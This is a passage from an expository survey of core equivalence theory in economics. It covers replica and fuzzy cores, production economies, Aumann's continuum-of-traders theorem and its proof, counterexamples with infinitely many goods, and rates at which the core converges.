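An economy with 200 A's and 100 B's has equal treatment, but adding one more B can destroy it. Nobody in the core can get more than the others would lose by leaving them out, which with 200 A's and 101 B's is about 0.356 for an A and 0.705 for a B. Any two A's and one B must also get at least 1.414 between them, because they could leave and share that amount. These limits keep every A between 0.353 and 0.356, so identical traders may get different amounts, but in a market of this size the difference is less than one percent.

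Bejan and Gómez (2018), in *Equal treatment without large numbers*, show that in games where players can transfer utility, the core treats identical players equally if and only if no player needs the participation of all their substitutes to attain their core payoff. In the example with three traders, the A who gets 0.414 needs the other A, because without that A, the remaining A and B would have only 1 to share, and B already gets 0.9. When there are two B's, each A can pair with a B and do without the other A.

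### Fractional participation

The proof requires many copies only in order to get the right proportions of each type. One can get the same result in the original economy by letting traders join a coalition in part. A *fuzzy coalition* assigns each trader a participation rate $s_i$ between 0 and 1, not all zero. It blocks $x$ if there are bundles $y_i$ with

$$\sum_i s_i y_i = \sum_i s_i \omega_i \quad \text{and} \quad y_i \succ_i x_i \text{ whenever } s_i > 0.$$

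The *fuzzy core* is the set of allocations that no fuzzy coalition blocks. If we write $z_i = y_i - \omega_i$ and divide the rates by their sum, the first condition becomes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i = 0$. A fuzzy coalition can therefore block exactly when $P$ contains zero, so the hyperplane argument applies without replicas.

With one A and one B in the square-root example, ordinary coalitions cannot block $t = 0.4$, but a fuzzy coalition of all of A and half of B can, because it has the same proportions as two A's and one B. Fuzzy coalitions can combine A and B in any proportion, so only $t = 1/2$ is in the fuzzy core. More generally, Allouch and Predtetchinski (2005) report a result by Florenzano that the limit of the cores of the replicas is the fuzzy core. They also prove that the fuzzy core of an exchange economy is not empty, without taking the limit.

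Two people who can divide their goods will not necessarily reach market prices by bargaining. A trader who participates at a rate of one half contributes half of their endowment and receives half of $y_i$, but the definition of the fuzzy core compares the whole of $y_i$ with $x_i$. That makes sense if half the traders of a type join, or if a trader can make equally good arrangements elsewhere with the other half of their goods. In a two-person economy, there is nobody else to make them with. The fuzzy core is a convenient description of a market with many copies of each trader, and it assumes the outside options that those copies provide.

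### Production

Debreu and Scarf also covered production in a special case, where all coalitions have access to the same technology and it has constant returns to scale, meaning that any possible production plan is also possible at any larger or smaller scale. A coalition can then block if its members' preferred net trades add up to something it can produce, even if the sum isn't zero. The proof separates $P$ from the set of production plans with a hyperplane. Because plans can be scaled freely, the hyperplane must still pass through the origin, and profits at the resulting prices are at most zero, so there are no profits to distribute.

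With decreasing returns, profits can be positive and someone must receive them. Lopes and Turchick (2026), in *Core equivalence in coalition production economies*, study a model in which each coalition $S$ has its own set $Y(S)$ of production plans. People who join forces can produce at least as much as they could separately. In a competitive equilibrium, each person also receives a dividend, and no coalition can earn a profit at the market prices greater than its members' combined dividends. Otherwise, it would set up its own firm.

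Volker Böhm published a limit theorem for economies of this kind in 1974, but Lopes and Turchick found a gap in the proof. It assumes that the separating hyperplane passes through the origin, as if total profit were always zero. Their counterexample to this step has a single person who owns 4 units of good 1 and 1 unit of good 2, has utility $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$, and can turn $z$ units of good 1 into $2\sqrt{z}$ units of good 2. This person does best by turning 1 unit of good 1 into 2 units of good 2 and consuming 3 units of each. Copies of this person have no better option, so the allocation is in the core of every replica. The prices that support it are equal, and if both are 1, the production plan earns a profit of 1. No prices with zero profit could support the allocation, because a small enough amount of production is profitable whenever good 2 has a positive price.

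To close the gap, Lopes and Turchick adapt Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn's 1971 device of counting people as inputs to production. Doubling both the people and the materials then doubles what can be produced, so returns are constant again, and the Debreu–Scarf argument works in a space with one extra dimension for each type. The hyperplane now gives a price for each type's participation as well as for each good. These extra prices are the dividends, and in the example the person's dividend is 1.

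Arrow and Hahn's version relied on a continuity assumption about how production possibilities vary with the mix of people. Lopes and Turchick show that this assumption is much stronger than it looks, because it implies that any one person could carry out alone every plan that the rest of society can carry out regardless of scale. They avoid the assumption by constructing the production possibilities for arbitrary mixtures from those of coalitions with whole numbers of people. They prove that the allocations in the core of every replica are exactly those that are competitive in every replica. They consider Böhm's result essentially correct, but their proof does not establish it as stated, because it requires that multiplying any coalition by $n$ multiplies its production possibilities by $n$. Böhm assumed this only for coalitions with equal numbers of every type.

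The phrase "competitive in every replica" is needed because copying an economy with production can change its competitive equilibria, whereas copying a pure exchange economy does not. With production, a larger economy can have teams that were impossible before, such as ten outfield players with one goalkeeper, so an equilibrium of the original economy may not be an equilibrium of its replicas. Replication can then shrink the set of equilibria along with the core.

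### How much depends on exact copies

Edgeworth introduced identical twins "for the sake of illustration (not of argument)" and asserted that the theorem extends to "unequal numbers and natures". Debreu and Scarf's proof does not cover these cases, and Debreu later said that the theorem "remained special" for this reason. Aumann objected that the number of traders of each type must be very large compared with the number of types, which seemed "far from economic reality". A million people who all differ slightly form a starting economy with a million types and one trader of each, and the theorem applies only to what would happen if everyone in it were copied repeatedly.

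Later results did not require replicating the economy. Anderson (1981), in *Core Theory with Strongly Convex Preferences*, proved a limit theorem for general sequences of economies. The theorem requires the largest endowment to be small compared with the total and preferences to satisfy a uniform convexity condition, but it allows preferences to be incomplete or intransitive. Lopes and Turchick note that results for more general ways of enlarging an economy typically show that core allocations are approximately competitive, without the exact equivalence that replication gives.

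Exact copies therefore seem to matter more for the neatness of the theorem than for its economic content. Replication also implicitly makes a more substantive assumption, that everyone's holdings become a negligible share of the total as the economy grows. Even a trader who was the only owner of some good acquires competitors with just as much of it. Real markets can violate this assumption by adding buyers while one seller still owns the whole supply. Anderson's condition on the largest endowment makes the assumption explicit.

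## Aumann's theorem for a continuum of traders

Aumann built into his model the assumption that every trader is a negligible part of the market. He found it paradoxical that earlier economists had routinely assumed perfect competition, in which no individual can influence prices, but used models with a finite number of traders. In a finite market, each trader makes up a definite fraction of the total, so a change in one trader's offers can change prices. Abraham Wald, a pioneer of equilibrium theory, acknowledged that his results depended on all traders believing that their own transactions don't affect prices, but he kept the finite model. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, likewise observes that individuals in a finite economy nearly always have some influence over prices, which calls into question the assumption that they take prices as given.

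For an individual trader's influence to be exactly zero, there must be infinitely many traders. An infinite list of traders numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on is not enough, because if each has zero weight, all of them together have zero weight too. Representing traders as the points of a line segment avoids this problem, because each point has zero length but the segment does not.

In an interview quoted in HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*, Aumann recalled where the idea of a continuum of traders came from. John Milnor and Shapley had studied voting with a few large voters and an "ocean" of small ones. At a 1961 conference in Princeton, Scarf presented a core theorem for a countable infinity of traders, and Aumann thought that "the continuum just has to be the right way of doing that". Karl Vind proved Aumann's theorem by a different method at almost the same time.

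### The model

The set of traders is the interval $T = [0, 1]$. A trader's position on the line is only a name and has no economic meaning. Trader $t$ has an endowment $\omega(t)$ and preferences $\succ_t$, and there are finitely many goods. An allocation is a function $x$ that gives each trader a bundle $x(t)$, with an integral in place of the usual sum:

$$\int_T x(t)\,dt = \int_T \omega(t)\,dt.$$

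Since the interval has length 1, these totals are also averages per trader. If every trader holds two units of a good, the total is two. Aumann suggests thinking of an individual's bundle as infinitesimal, because only a group with positive length can add a nonzero amount to the total.

A coalition is a measurable subset $S$ of $T$, meaning a set that has a well-defined total length. This length is the coalition's share of the population. A coalition of length zero is *null*, and any finite number of traders is null, even a billion. A coalition $S$ that is not null blocks $x$ if there is an allocation $y$ with

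$$\int_S y(t)\,dt = \int_S \omega(t)\,dt \quad \text{and} \quad y(t) \succ_t x(t) \text{ for every } t \in S.$$

In a competitive equilibrium, *almost every* trader (all but a null set) has the best bundle their endowment can buy. Null sets do not matter in this model because changing a function on one does not change its integral.

Aumann's theorem states that the core of such a market is exactly the set of equilibrium allocations. It makes four assumptions:

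- *Every good is present*: the total endowment contains a positive amount of each good.
- *More is better*: a trader prefers $y$ to $x$ whenever $y$ contains at least as much of every good and more of some good.
- *Continuity*: the same condition as in the Debreu–Scarf theorem.
- *Measurability*: for any two allocations $x$ and $y$, the traders who prefer $y(t)$ to $x(t)$ form a measurable set.

The theorem does not require convex preferences. Traders need not be able to rank every pair of bundles, and a trader may prefer $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ without preferring $x$ to $z$. A trader may own only one good, or nothing at all. Traders may all have different tastes and endowments, so the theorem covers the cases that Debreu and Scarf's replicas leave out.

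Aumann points out that the theorem is false without the first assumption. Suppose everyone owns one unit of good 2, nobody owns any of good 1, and everyone has utility $\sqrt{x} + y$. No group can gain by trading, so the endowment is in the core. But the marginal utility of good 1 is infinite at zero, so everyone would want to buy some at any finite price. No prices support the endowment, and the market has no equilibrium.

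Aumann's theorem needs measurability even with two goods, although Aumann describes it as a purely technical condition. Tourky and Yannelis (2001) show this in *Markets with Many More Agents than Commodities*. In a version of their example, everyone owns one unit of each good. Traders in a set $V$ have utility $x + 2y$, and the others have utility $2x + y$, so members of the two groups would gain by swapping. But $V$ is a non-measurable set whose only measurable subsets are null. Such sets exist, although they cannot be constructed explicitly. Suppose a coalition blocks the endowment. Any members whose new bundle satisfies $2x + y \le 3$ must belong to $V$, because the bundle would not make the others better off. These members form a measurable set, so they are null. Almost everyone in the coalition then has a bundle worth more than 3 at prices of 2 and 1, which is impossible because their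 endowments are worth exactly 3 each. The allocation in which nobody trades is therefore in the core, because the model allows only measurable coalitions and none of them can sort the two groups.

### The square-root example without whole numbers

Let half the traders be A's and half B's, and suppose again that each A gets $t$ units of both goods and each B gets $1 - t$. As in the replica economies, a coalition can block a share $t$ below one half if its ratio of A's to B's is above 1 but below $((1-t)/t)^2$. A finite economy has no coalitions with ratios very close to 1, but a continuum has coalitions with every ratio, so some coalition can block any $t$ below one half. At $t = 0.499$, for example, the upper limit is about 1.008, and a coalition of all the A's and 99.5 percent of the B's can block. The same argument with the types exchanged rules out every $t$ above one half.

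Strictly speaking, this example violates the second assumption, because more of good 1 is useless to a trader who has none of good 2. But it still shows how a continuum helps, because for each non-competitive share the market already contains a coalition that can block it, so no larger replica is needed.

### The proof

An equilibrium allocation is in the core for the same reason as in a finite market, with integrals instead of sums. For the converse, let $x$ be in the core, and let $P_t$ be the set of net trades that would leave trader $t$ better off than under $x$. As in the Debreu–Scarf proof, we want to find prices at which all these trades cost at least zero. That proof uses many identical copies of each trader, but here each trader may be the only one of their kind and has measure zero, so we have to find groups of positive measure whose members would all accept the same trade.

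For each net trade $r$ whose coordinates are all rational, if the set of traders who would gain from $r$ is null, we remove those traders from consideration. There are only countably many rational trades, and a countable union of null sets is null, so the set $U$ of remaining traders contains almost everyone. If anyone in $U$ would gain from a rational trade, then so would a group of positive length.

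*Zero is not in the interior.* Let $P$ be the convex hull of all the sets $P_t$ with $t$ in $U$, and suppose that zero lies in its interior. Then $P$ also contains a point with only negative coordinates. That point is a weighted average of trades $z_1, \dots, z_k$ that some traders $t_1, \dots, t_k$ would like. By continuity, rational trades $r_i$ close to the $z_i$, with rational weights $\gamma_i$, will also do:

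$$\sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i r_i = -r, \quad \text{where every coordinate of } r \text{ is positive.}$$

People who made these trades in these proportions would have some of every good left over. Pick any other trader $t_0$ in $U$ and offer a large rational multiple $r_0 = \alpha r$ of the surplus. If $\alpha$ is large enough, $t_0$ gets more of everything than under $x$ and so gains. Rescaling the weights to

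$$\alpha_0 = \frac{1}{\alpha + 1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\alpha \gamma_i}{\alpha + 1}$$

makes the trades balance exactly, since $\sum_{i=0}^k \alpha_i r_i = 0$.

A few traders cannot form a blocking coalition in this model. But each $r_i$ is a rational trade that someone in $U$ would like, so a group of positive length would like it. For small enough $\delta$, we can choose disjoint groups $S_0, \dots, S_k$ with lengths $\delta\alpha_0, \dots, \delta\alpha_k$, such that everyone in $S_i$ gains from $r_i$. Their trades add up to $\delta \sum_i \alpha_i r_i = 0$, so together they can block $x$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is in the core.

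The members of $S_i$ may have very different tastes and endowments, as long as they all gain from the same trade. Aumann compares this step to approximating an arbitrary function by one that takes finitely many values.

*Finding the prices.* Since zero is not in the interior of $P$, a hyperplane through zero again gives a price list $p \ne 0$. At these prices, any bundle that a trader in $U$ prefers to $x(t)$ costs at least as much as the trader's endowment. No price can be negative, because traders always gain from a large enough increase in every good, whatever its proportions.

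This step shows that almost every trader's bundle is worth exactly what the trader brought. The argument is the same as in the replica proof, with integrals in place of sums.

*No bundle within budget is better.* First, all prices are positive. Suppose good 1 were free and good 2 were not. Some of good 2 is in the market, so a group of positive length holds some of it. By continuity, each member would give up a small enough amount of good 2 for a whole unit of good 1. The trade would give them a better bundle that costs less than their endowment, which the prices rule out.

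So any trader who owns something has positive wealth, and continuity implies, as in the replica proof, that every better bundle costs strictly more than the endowment. A trader who owns nothing can afford only the empty bundle. Therefore $x$ is a competitive allocation.

### How averaging replaces convexity

The proof uses the convexity of the hull $P$ and does not assume that anyone's preferences are convex. A coalition can assign different trades to different members, so it can achieve a weighted average of trades even if no single member would accept that average.

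For example, suppose everyone owns one unit of each of two goods and has utility $x^2 + y^2$. These traders dislike variety, since the bundle $(1, 1)$ gives a utility of 2, while $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both give 4. At equal prices, everyone wants either two units of good 1 or two units of good 2. At any other prices, everyone wants only the cheaper good.

With three traders there is no equilibrium, because at equal prices the demand for good 1 is 0, 2, 4 or 6 units and the supply is 3. The core is also empty. Any two traders can leave and get a utility of 4 each, so at most one of the three can have less than 4, and that trader must have at least 2, the utility of not trading. The only allocation that meets both conditions gives the traders $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. But the traders with $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ can both gain by leaving together and dividing the goods they started with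 into $(0, 1.5)$ and $(2, 0.5)$. In the continuum, half the traders take $(2, 0)$ and the other half take $(0, 2)$, so the average is $(1, 1)$, which is what is available.

This works because a continuum contains groups of every size between nobody and everybody. Lyapunov's theorem extends the point to several totals at once. If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are finite measures on the set of traders, and none of them gives positive weight to an indivisible trader, then the set of possible values

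$$\{(\mu_1(S), \dots, \mu_k(S)) : S \text{ measurable}\}$$

is convex. Suppose that one plan would give the traders bundles $f(t)$ and another would give them $g(t)$. By the theorem, there is a group $E$ that accounts for a fraction $\alpha$ of every good handed out under the first plan, and also for a fraction $\alpha$ of every good handed out under the second. If the members of $E$ receive $f(t)$ and everyone else receives $g(t)$, the total is

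$$\alpha \int_T f(t)\,dt + (1 - \alpha) \int_T g(t)\,dt.$$

Any average of two achievable totals is therefore achievable. HET Website's *Aumann's Core Equivalence Theorem* compares this to adding many circles with small dents in different places, where the dents affect the shape of the sum less and less as more circles are added. It also gives a shorter proof of the core theorem based on Lyapunov's result. Each trader makes either a net trade that they like or a net trade of zero. The set of all possible totals is then convex. If $x$ is in the core, this set contains no total whose coordinates are all negative, so a hyperplane again gives the prices. Aumann's 1964 proof does not need Lyapunov's theorem, because it builds the required proportions directly from the groups $S_i$.

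The core theorem does not show that an equilibrium exists, so the core and the set of equilibria could both be empty. *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann 1964), a memorandum whose journal version appeared in 1966, proves that a continuum market always has an equilibrium, even when preferences are not convex. The proof assumes that traders rank all bundles consistently. *Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders and Incomplete Preferences* (Schmeidler 1969) drops the assumption that they can compare every pair of bundles.

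### What a continuum can tell us about finite markets

No real market has a continuum of traders, but Aumann defends the assumption by pointing out that no real fluid has a continuum of particles either. Physicists treat water as continuous because they can then use calculus, whereas tracking every molecule would be hopeless. To an economist who works with national figures, an individual shopper is as anonymous as a molecule, even though a shopping centre does not look continuous in the way that water does. Aumann says the comparison fails for firms such as General Motors, which are not anonymous. A market with such firms needs a mixed model, with a few individually significant traders and a continuum of small ones.

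HET Website quotes Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1974 called the work a "fanciful extension" of core theory. He thought it might remain a brilliant but unused piece of mathematics, or become useful once economists accounted for the barriers that stop people from forming coalitions. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen considered core theory a prime example of "empty mathematization".

I think the more serious question is whether the theorem tells us anything about a market with, say, a million traders.

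Aumann stresses that the theorem is false for any finite number of traders, and by itself it gives no estimate of how far the core of a finite market is from the equilibria. According to the HET Website, if the theorem holds in the limiting case, looking for a general convergence result is at least not hopeless. Donald Brown and Abraham Robinson obtained one in 1973, showing that the equivalence is approximately true in a precise sense for large finite economies.

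The traders who dislike variety illustrate this kind of approximation. A market of 1,001 such traders still has no exact equilibrium. But if 500 take two units of good 1 and 501 take two units of good 2, demand differs from supply by only one unit of each good out of 1,001. The continuum model omits this mismatch, which matters little in a market of that size.

### As many goods as traders

Aumann's model has finitely many goods. The 1964 paper remarks that a continuum of goods "would serve no useful purpose", since the theorem already holds for any finite number. But economists often want infinitely many, because a good delivered on a different date, or only if some event happens, counts as a different good. A finite list therefore implies a last date and a limited number of possible events.

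According to Jean-François Mertens, whom Tourky and Yannelis quote, Aumann later asked whether the theorem depends on there being many more traders than goods. Tourky and Yannelis show that it does. Their main example has one common good and a special good $t$ for each trader $t$. Everyone starts with one unit of the common good, and trader $t$'s utility is the amount of the common good plus the amount of good $t$ that the trader holds. Traders may hold negative amounts of the special goods, as debts, provided they have enough of the common good.

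Trader 0.2 could promise trader 0.7 a tenth of a unit of good 0.7 in return for a tenth of a unit of good 0.2, and both would be better off. All the other traders could pair up in the same way. Even so, the allocation in which nobody trades is in the core.

The reason is how the model adds up bundles. With infinitely many goods, it needs a more general integral. Tourky and Yannelis use the Bochner integral, which applies only to allocations that can be approximated by ones with finitely many different bundles. In their example, each bundle contains only countably many goods, so such an allocation involves only countably many goods in total, apart from what it gives to a null set of traders. Almost every trader $t$ therefore gets none of good $t$. A coalition cannot give all its members more of the common good, so it could block only by giving many of them some of their own special good, which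 the integral rules out. Traders 0.2 and 0.7 cannot block by swapping because two traders form a null set, and a plan in which everyone makes such a swap is not allowed because it has no Bochner integral.

The no-trade allocation is not an equilibrium either. Trader $t$ would choose not to trade only if good $t$ cost as much as the common good and every other special good were free. No price list can meet these conditions for all traders. In fact, the example has no equilibrium under this integral.

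The failure corresponds to the first step of Aumann's proof, which discards one null set of traders for each rational trade. This is harmless when there are countably many such sets. In this example, a trade that provides good $t$ may appeal to trader $t$ alone, so discarding every trader whose favourite trade appeals only to a null set would leave no traders.

The Pettis integral, a more permissive way of adding up, allows the swaps, and the example then has an equilibrium. But it lets goods be created out of nothing. If every trader $t$ receives a unit of good $t$, each good goes to only one trader, who is negligible, so the total of every good is zero. Tourky and Yannelis regard this as a reason not to use such integrals. Their example shows that a continuum stops being a good idealization of a large market when the trades that matter each involve a negligible number of people. It is hard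 to read it as a prediction that people would leave easy gains unrealized.

### Counting traders and goods

Greinecker and Podczeck (2015), in *Edgeworth's conjecture and the number of agents and commodities*, turn "many more agents than commodities" into an exact condition. They measure the number of agents by the smallest number of null sets whose union is not null, which is always uncountable. They measure the number of commodities by the smallest number of bundles whose combinations can approximate every other bundle. The condition holds when the first number is larger than the second.

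The condition always holds with finitely many goods, and it holds with infinitely many if a countable list of bundles can approximate the rest. This is consistent with *Edgeworth's conjecture in economies with a continuum of agents and commodities* (Rustichini and Yannelis, 1991), which extends Aumann's theorem to many such cases. Tourky and Yannelis had counted the bundles needed to construct every other bundle exactly, and by that measure the condition would fail even where the theorem holds.

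For a large class of markets that use the Bochner integral, Greinecker and Podczeck prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient. If it holds, the core equals the set of equilibria under Aumann's original assumptions. Otherwise, some market satisfies those assumptions but has a core allocation that is not competitive.

In some models, however, the number of goods does not matter. Greinecker and Podczeck also study a setting from Mertens in which a bundle is a bounded function over a range of goods, such as consumption at different dates. Bundles that differ only on a very small part of the range count as close together, so traders with continuous preferences cannot care strongly about a single good. Greinecker and Podczeck prove that the core theorem then holds for any number of goods if either of two further conditions is met. The first ensures that small groups of sellers cannot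 corner any part of the market. The second limits how much traders' valuations can differ, so that small groups of buyers have no special power.

Lyapunov's theorem can fail when there are infinitely many goods, because a single group $E$ would have to split the total of every good in the same proportion, and such a group may not exist. Podczeck (1997) notes that a continuum of traders therefore no longer guarantees that total demand is convex. Requiring many agents of every type restores the guarantee, but this assumption is close to the replicas that Aumann had hoped to avoid.

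### Thin markets

The economic meaning of these results is clearest for differentiated goods, which vary continuously in quality, location or design. A painter may be a negligible part of the economy but the only supplier of their own paintings. Ostroy and Zame (1994), in *Nonatomic Economies and the Boundaries of Perfect Competition*, construct a market with a continuum of traders and a continuum of differentiated goods. It has competitive equilibria, but competition is imperfect even though no trader is large. Individuals can affect prices, and the core is strictly larger than the set of equilibria.

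Ostroy and Zame identify the missing condition as *thick* markets, and either of two kinds of thickness is enough to make the core coincide with the equilibria. Greinecker and Podczeck (2017) explain in *Core equivalence with differentiated commodities* that markets are physically thick if every good has many suppliers, and economically thick if consumers are sufficiently willing to substitute similar goods. The painter has little bargaining power if many others sell the same prints, or if buyers are almost as happy with a similar painting by someone else.

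Core convergence can fail in large finite markets even where the continuum theorem holds. Anderson and Zame (1997), in *Edgeworth's Conjecture with Infinitely many Commodities*, give a sequence of ever larger economies whose core allocations do not become approximately competitive, although, with the same space of goods, convergence holds for replicas and equivalence holds for a continuum. They attribute the difference to measurability, which also lets Aumann find large groups who would accept the same trade. In a continuum model, measurability implies that almost all traders resemble many others. A growing finite economy need not have this property, because each new trader can have tastes or goods unlike those of any existing trader.

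Anderson and Zame restore convergence for that space by assuming, among other things, that the value of an extra unit falls to zero as consumption grows without limit. In a second paper with the same main title, Anderson and Zame (1998) prove convergence for differentiated goods when endowments are bounded and traders' desires for goods are sufficiently alike. They also need either a common limit on the rates at which traders would exchange one good for another, or a stronger bound on endowments. With finitely many goods, having many small traders ensures this kind of thickness, but with infinitely many goods it must be assumed separately.

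## How fast the core shrinks and how large blocking coalitions must be

The theorems of Debreu and Scarf and of Aumann describe a limit that no actual market reaches. For a market of 200 or a million traders, we need to know how close the core is to the competitive equilibria. In the square-root example, the core with $n$ traders of each type is an interval of width about $1/(4n)$ around $t = 1/2$, so nobody ends up more than about $1/(8n)$ of each good away from the competitive bundle. The core shrinks at this rate in many economies, but far more slowly in some. Closeness can also be defined in several ways.

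### What can converge

Suppose $t = 0.49$ in the square-root example, so that each A holds 0.49 units of each good and each B holds 0.51. Prices in this section add up to 1.

- The *distance to equilibrium* is the difference between the traders' bundles and those in the nearest competitive equilibrium. The only equilibrium gives everyone half a unit of each good, so the distance is 0.01 of each good.
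- The *budget gap* is the difference between the cost of a trader's bundle and the value of the endowment, at some given prices. If both prices are 0.5, an A's endowment is worth 0.5 and the bundle costs 0.49, so the gap is 0.01.
- The *distance to demand* is the difference between a trader's bundle and the one that the trader would buy at those prices. At equal prices an A would buy half a unit of each good, so this distance is also 0.01 of each good.

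The last two measures depend on the prices, which need not be equal. Each A gives up 0.51 units of good 1 for 0.49 units of good 2, which is the rate of exchange when good 1 is priced at 0.49 and good 2 at 0.51. At these prices everyone's bundle costs what their endowment is worth, so the budget gap disappears. An A would now rather hold 0.5 units of good 1 and 0.48 units of good 2. But the difference hardly matters to the A, because the cheapest bundle that is as good as the current one costs only 0.0001 less.

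For a share of $t = 1/2 - \delta$, this saving is about $\delta^2$. At the edge of the core, $\delta$ is about $1/(8n)$, so the saving is about $1/(64n^2)$. With 100 traders of each type, the bundles can be 0.00125 away from equilibrium, but nobody could save more than about 0.0000016 by trading at the going rate.

Anderson (1987), in *Gap-minimizing prices and quadratic core convergence*, found this quadratic rate for the competitive gap in a large class of smooth economies. The gap measures in money how far an allocation and a list of prices are from meeting the conditions for equilibrium. At the prices that minimize it, the gap shrinks with the inverse square of the number of traders. This holds for every trader in replica economies, and on average in more general sequences of economies. Traders in a large market can therefore be almost indistinguishable from price-takers while their bundles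 still differ measurably from the equilibrium ones.

### Why the usual rate is 1/n

Debreu (1975), in *The rate of convergence of the core of an economy*, proved that when preferences are smooth, the core's distance to equilibrium in replica economies shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, for any number of goods and types. The result may not hold for some endowments, but these form a closed set of measure zero.

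A rough calculation shows where the rate comes from. Take an efficient allocation among $N$ traders, with prices at which everyone is content with the proportions of their bundle. Suppose that one trader's bundle is worth $g$ more than that trader's endowment. The others can leave this trader out and divide what they save, so that each adds $(x_i - \omega_i)/(N-1)$ to their own bundle. This addition is worth $g/(N-1)$ to each of them. It comes in the wrong proportions, though, since it usually contains more of some goods and less of others. If indifference curves are smooth, a small change in the wrong proportions does harm proportional to the square of its size, or $C/(N-1)^2$ for some constant $C$. The others gain by leaving if

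$$\frac{g}{N-1} > \frac{C}{(N-1)^2}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad g > \frac{C}{N-1}.$$

In the core, the value of a trader's bundle can't exceed the value of their endowment by much more than $C/N$. This bound comes from the same kind of coalition that set the limits in the square-root example, the coalition of everyone except one B.

The calculation limits the budget gap, but getting from that gap to the distance to equilibrium requires the economy to be *regular*. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, a lecture to the 1974 congress of mathematicians, defines regularity using excess demand, which is total demand minus total supply as a function of prices. One good can be left out, since if all the other markets clear, so does the last. An economy is regular if the Jacobian determinant of the remaining excess demands is nonzero at every equilibrium.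 With two goods, this means that the graph of the remaining excess demand has a nonzero slope wherever it crosses or touches zero.

Economies that are not regular are called *critical*. For example, an economy is critical at the point where two equilibria merge before vanishing. In a regular economy, the budget gap grows at least in proportion to an efficient allocation's distance from an equilibrium, so a gap of order $1/n$ means a distance of order $1/n$. In a critical economy, the gap may grow only with the square of the distance. A gap of 1/10,000 can then mean a distance of around 1/100, and the core may shrink only like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

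Regularity also matters outside core theory. As Debreu explained in his Nobel lecture, a regular economy has separate equilibria that move continuously when the endowments change slightly. Without this, a small error in measuring the endowments could lead to quite different predictions. Critical economies, those that are not regular, form a negligible set, so a randomly chosen smooth economy is almost surely regular.

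Birgit Grodal extended the $1/n$ rate beyond replicas. In the version that Debreu presented at the congress, indifference surfaces are smooth, curved everywhere and never touch the axes, and the traders' tastes and endowments stay within a bounded range. Take any regular distribution of such traders. There is then a number $k$ such that, in every finite economy with a sufficiently similar distribution, each core allocation $x$ has an equilibrium allocation $x^*$ with

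$$\max_i \|x_i - x_i^*\| \le \frac{k}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of traders. The maximum means that nobody, however unusual, is further than $k/N$ from their equilibrium bundle. Cheng (1981), in *What is the Normal Rate of Convergence of the Core?*, reached the same rate for large regular economies under an indecomposability condition, and regarded it as the normal rate to the extent that this condition is harmless.

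A textbook exercise makes the constant visible. Caley (2004), in *Exercise 5.32*, works with one type that owns 8 units of good 1 and 2 of good 2 and another type that owns the reverse, so that the equilibrium gives everyone 5 of each. Let $r$ be the number of traders of each type, and suppose the first type gets $z$ units of both goods, with $z$ between 4 and 5. All $r$ traders of the first type can leave with $r-1$ of the second type, who keep what they had. This coalition blocks whenever

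$$r(5 - z) > \frac{(8-z)(z-2)}{2z}.$$

The right-hand side is never more than 1 in this range, so a core allocation can't be more than $1/r$ below the equilibrium.

The theorems of Debreu and Grodal do not, in general, give the size of $k$. Near a critical economy, $k$ can be huge because the budget gap grows very slowly with distance. We can therefore use the $1/n$ rate to estimate the effect of doubling the market, but it is a poor guide to how competitive a particular market already is.

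### Cores that shrink slowly

According to Debreu, Lloyd Shapley had found replica economies in 1975 whose cores converge arbitrarily slowly. Aumann (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of the core*, returned to the problem. Slow convergence is easy to produce by changing the utility function in the square-root example to

$$u(x, y) = \frac{x+y}{2} - \frac{|x-y|^\beta}{2(x+y)^{\beta-1}}, \qquad 1 \le \beta \le 2.$$

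The first term rewards quantity and the second penalizes imbalance. When $\beta = 1$, this is $\min\{x, y\}$, the utility of someone who needs left and right shoes in pairs. When $\beta = 2$, it is $2xy/(x+y)$, which is as smooth as $\sqrt{xy}$. For values in between, the indifference curves have infinite curvature where $x = y$, but no corner.

As before, a coalition of $a$ A's and $b$ B's can reach a total utility of $u(a, b)$ and divide it as it likes, and core allocations give each A a share $t$ of both goods. The coalition can block a share below one half if it has more A's than B's and

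$$\frac{1}{2} - t > \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b}\right)^{\beta-1}.$$

The most nearly balanced coalition with a surplus of A's again leaves out a single B, so $(a-b)/(a+b)$ is at least $1/(2n-1)$. The width of the core is therefore exactly

$$\frac{1}{(2n-1)^{\beta-1}}.$$

| Traders of each type | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1.5$ | $\beta = 1.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 1 |
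| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.071 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0071 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.00071 | 0.23 | 1 |

For every $\beta$ above 1, the competitive equilibrium is unique and the core converges to it. But when $\beta = 1.1$, the core still covers almost a quarter of the original bargaining range with a million traders of each type. Convergence is this slow because the harm from the slight imbalance created by leaving out one B is no longer negligible compared with the gain. Replacing the power $\beta$ with a suitable logarithmic penalty makes the core shrink only as fast as $1/\log n$.

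Shapley conjectured that such cases are rare, in the sense that for any fixed concave utility functions, the core shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ only for a set of endowments with measure zero. Debreu's theorem confirms this for preferences that are smooth enough, and the example here fits the pattern even though its preferences are not. Its core shrinks slowly only when the two goods are equally plentiful, so that everyone's bundle lies on the sharp bend. With $\beta = 1.5$ and 100 traders of each type, an A's utility can vary over a range of 0.071. If each A brings two units of good 1 instead of one, the range falls to about 0.004, and from there it shrinks like $1/n$.

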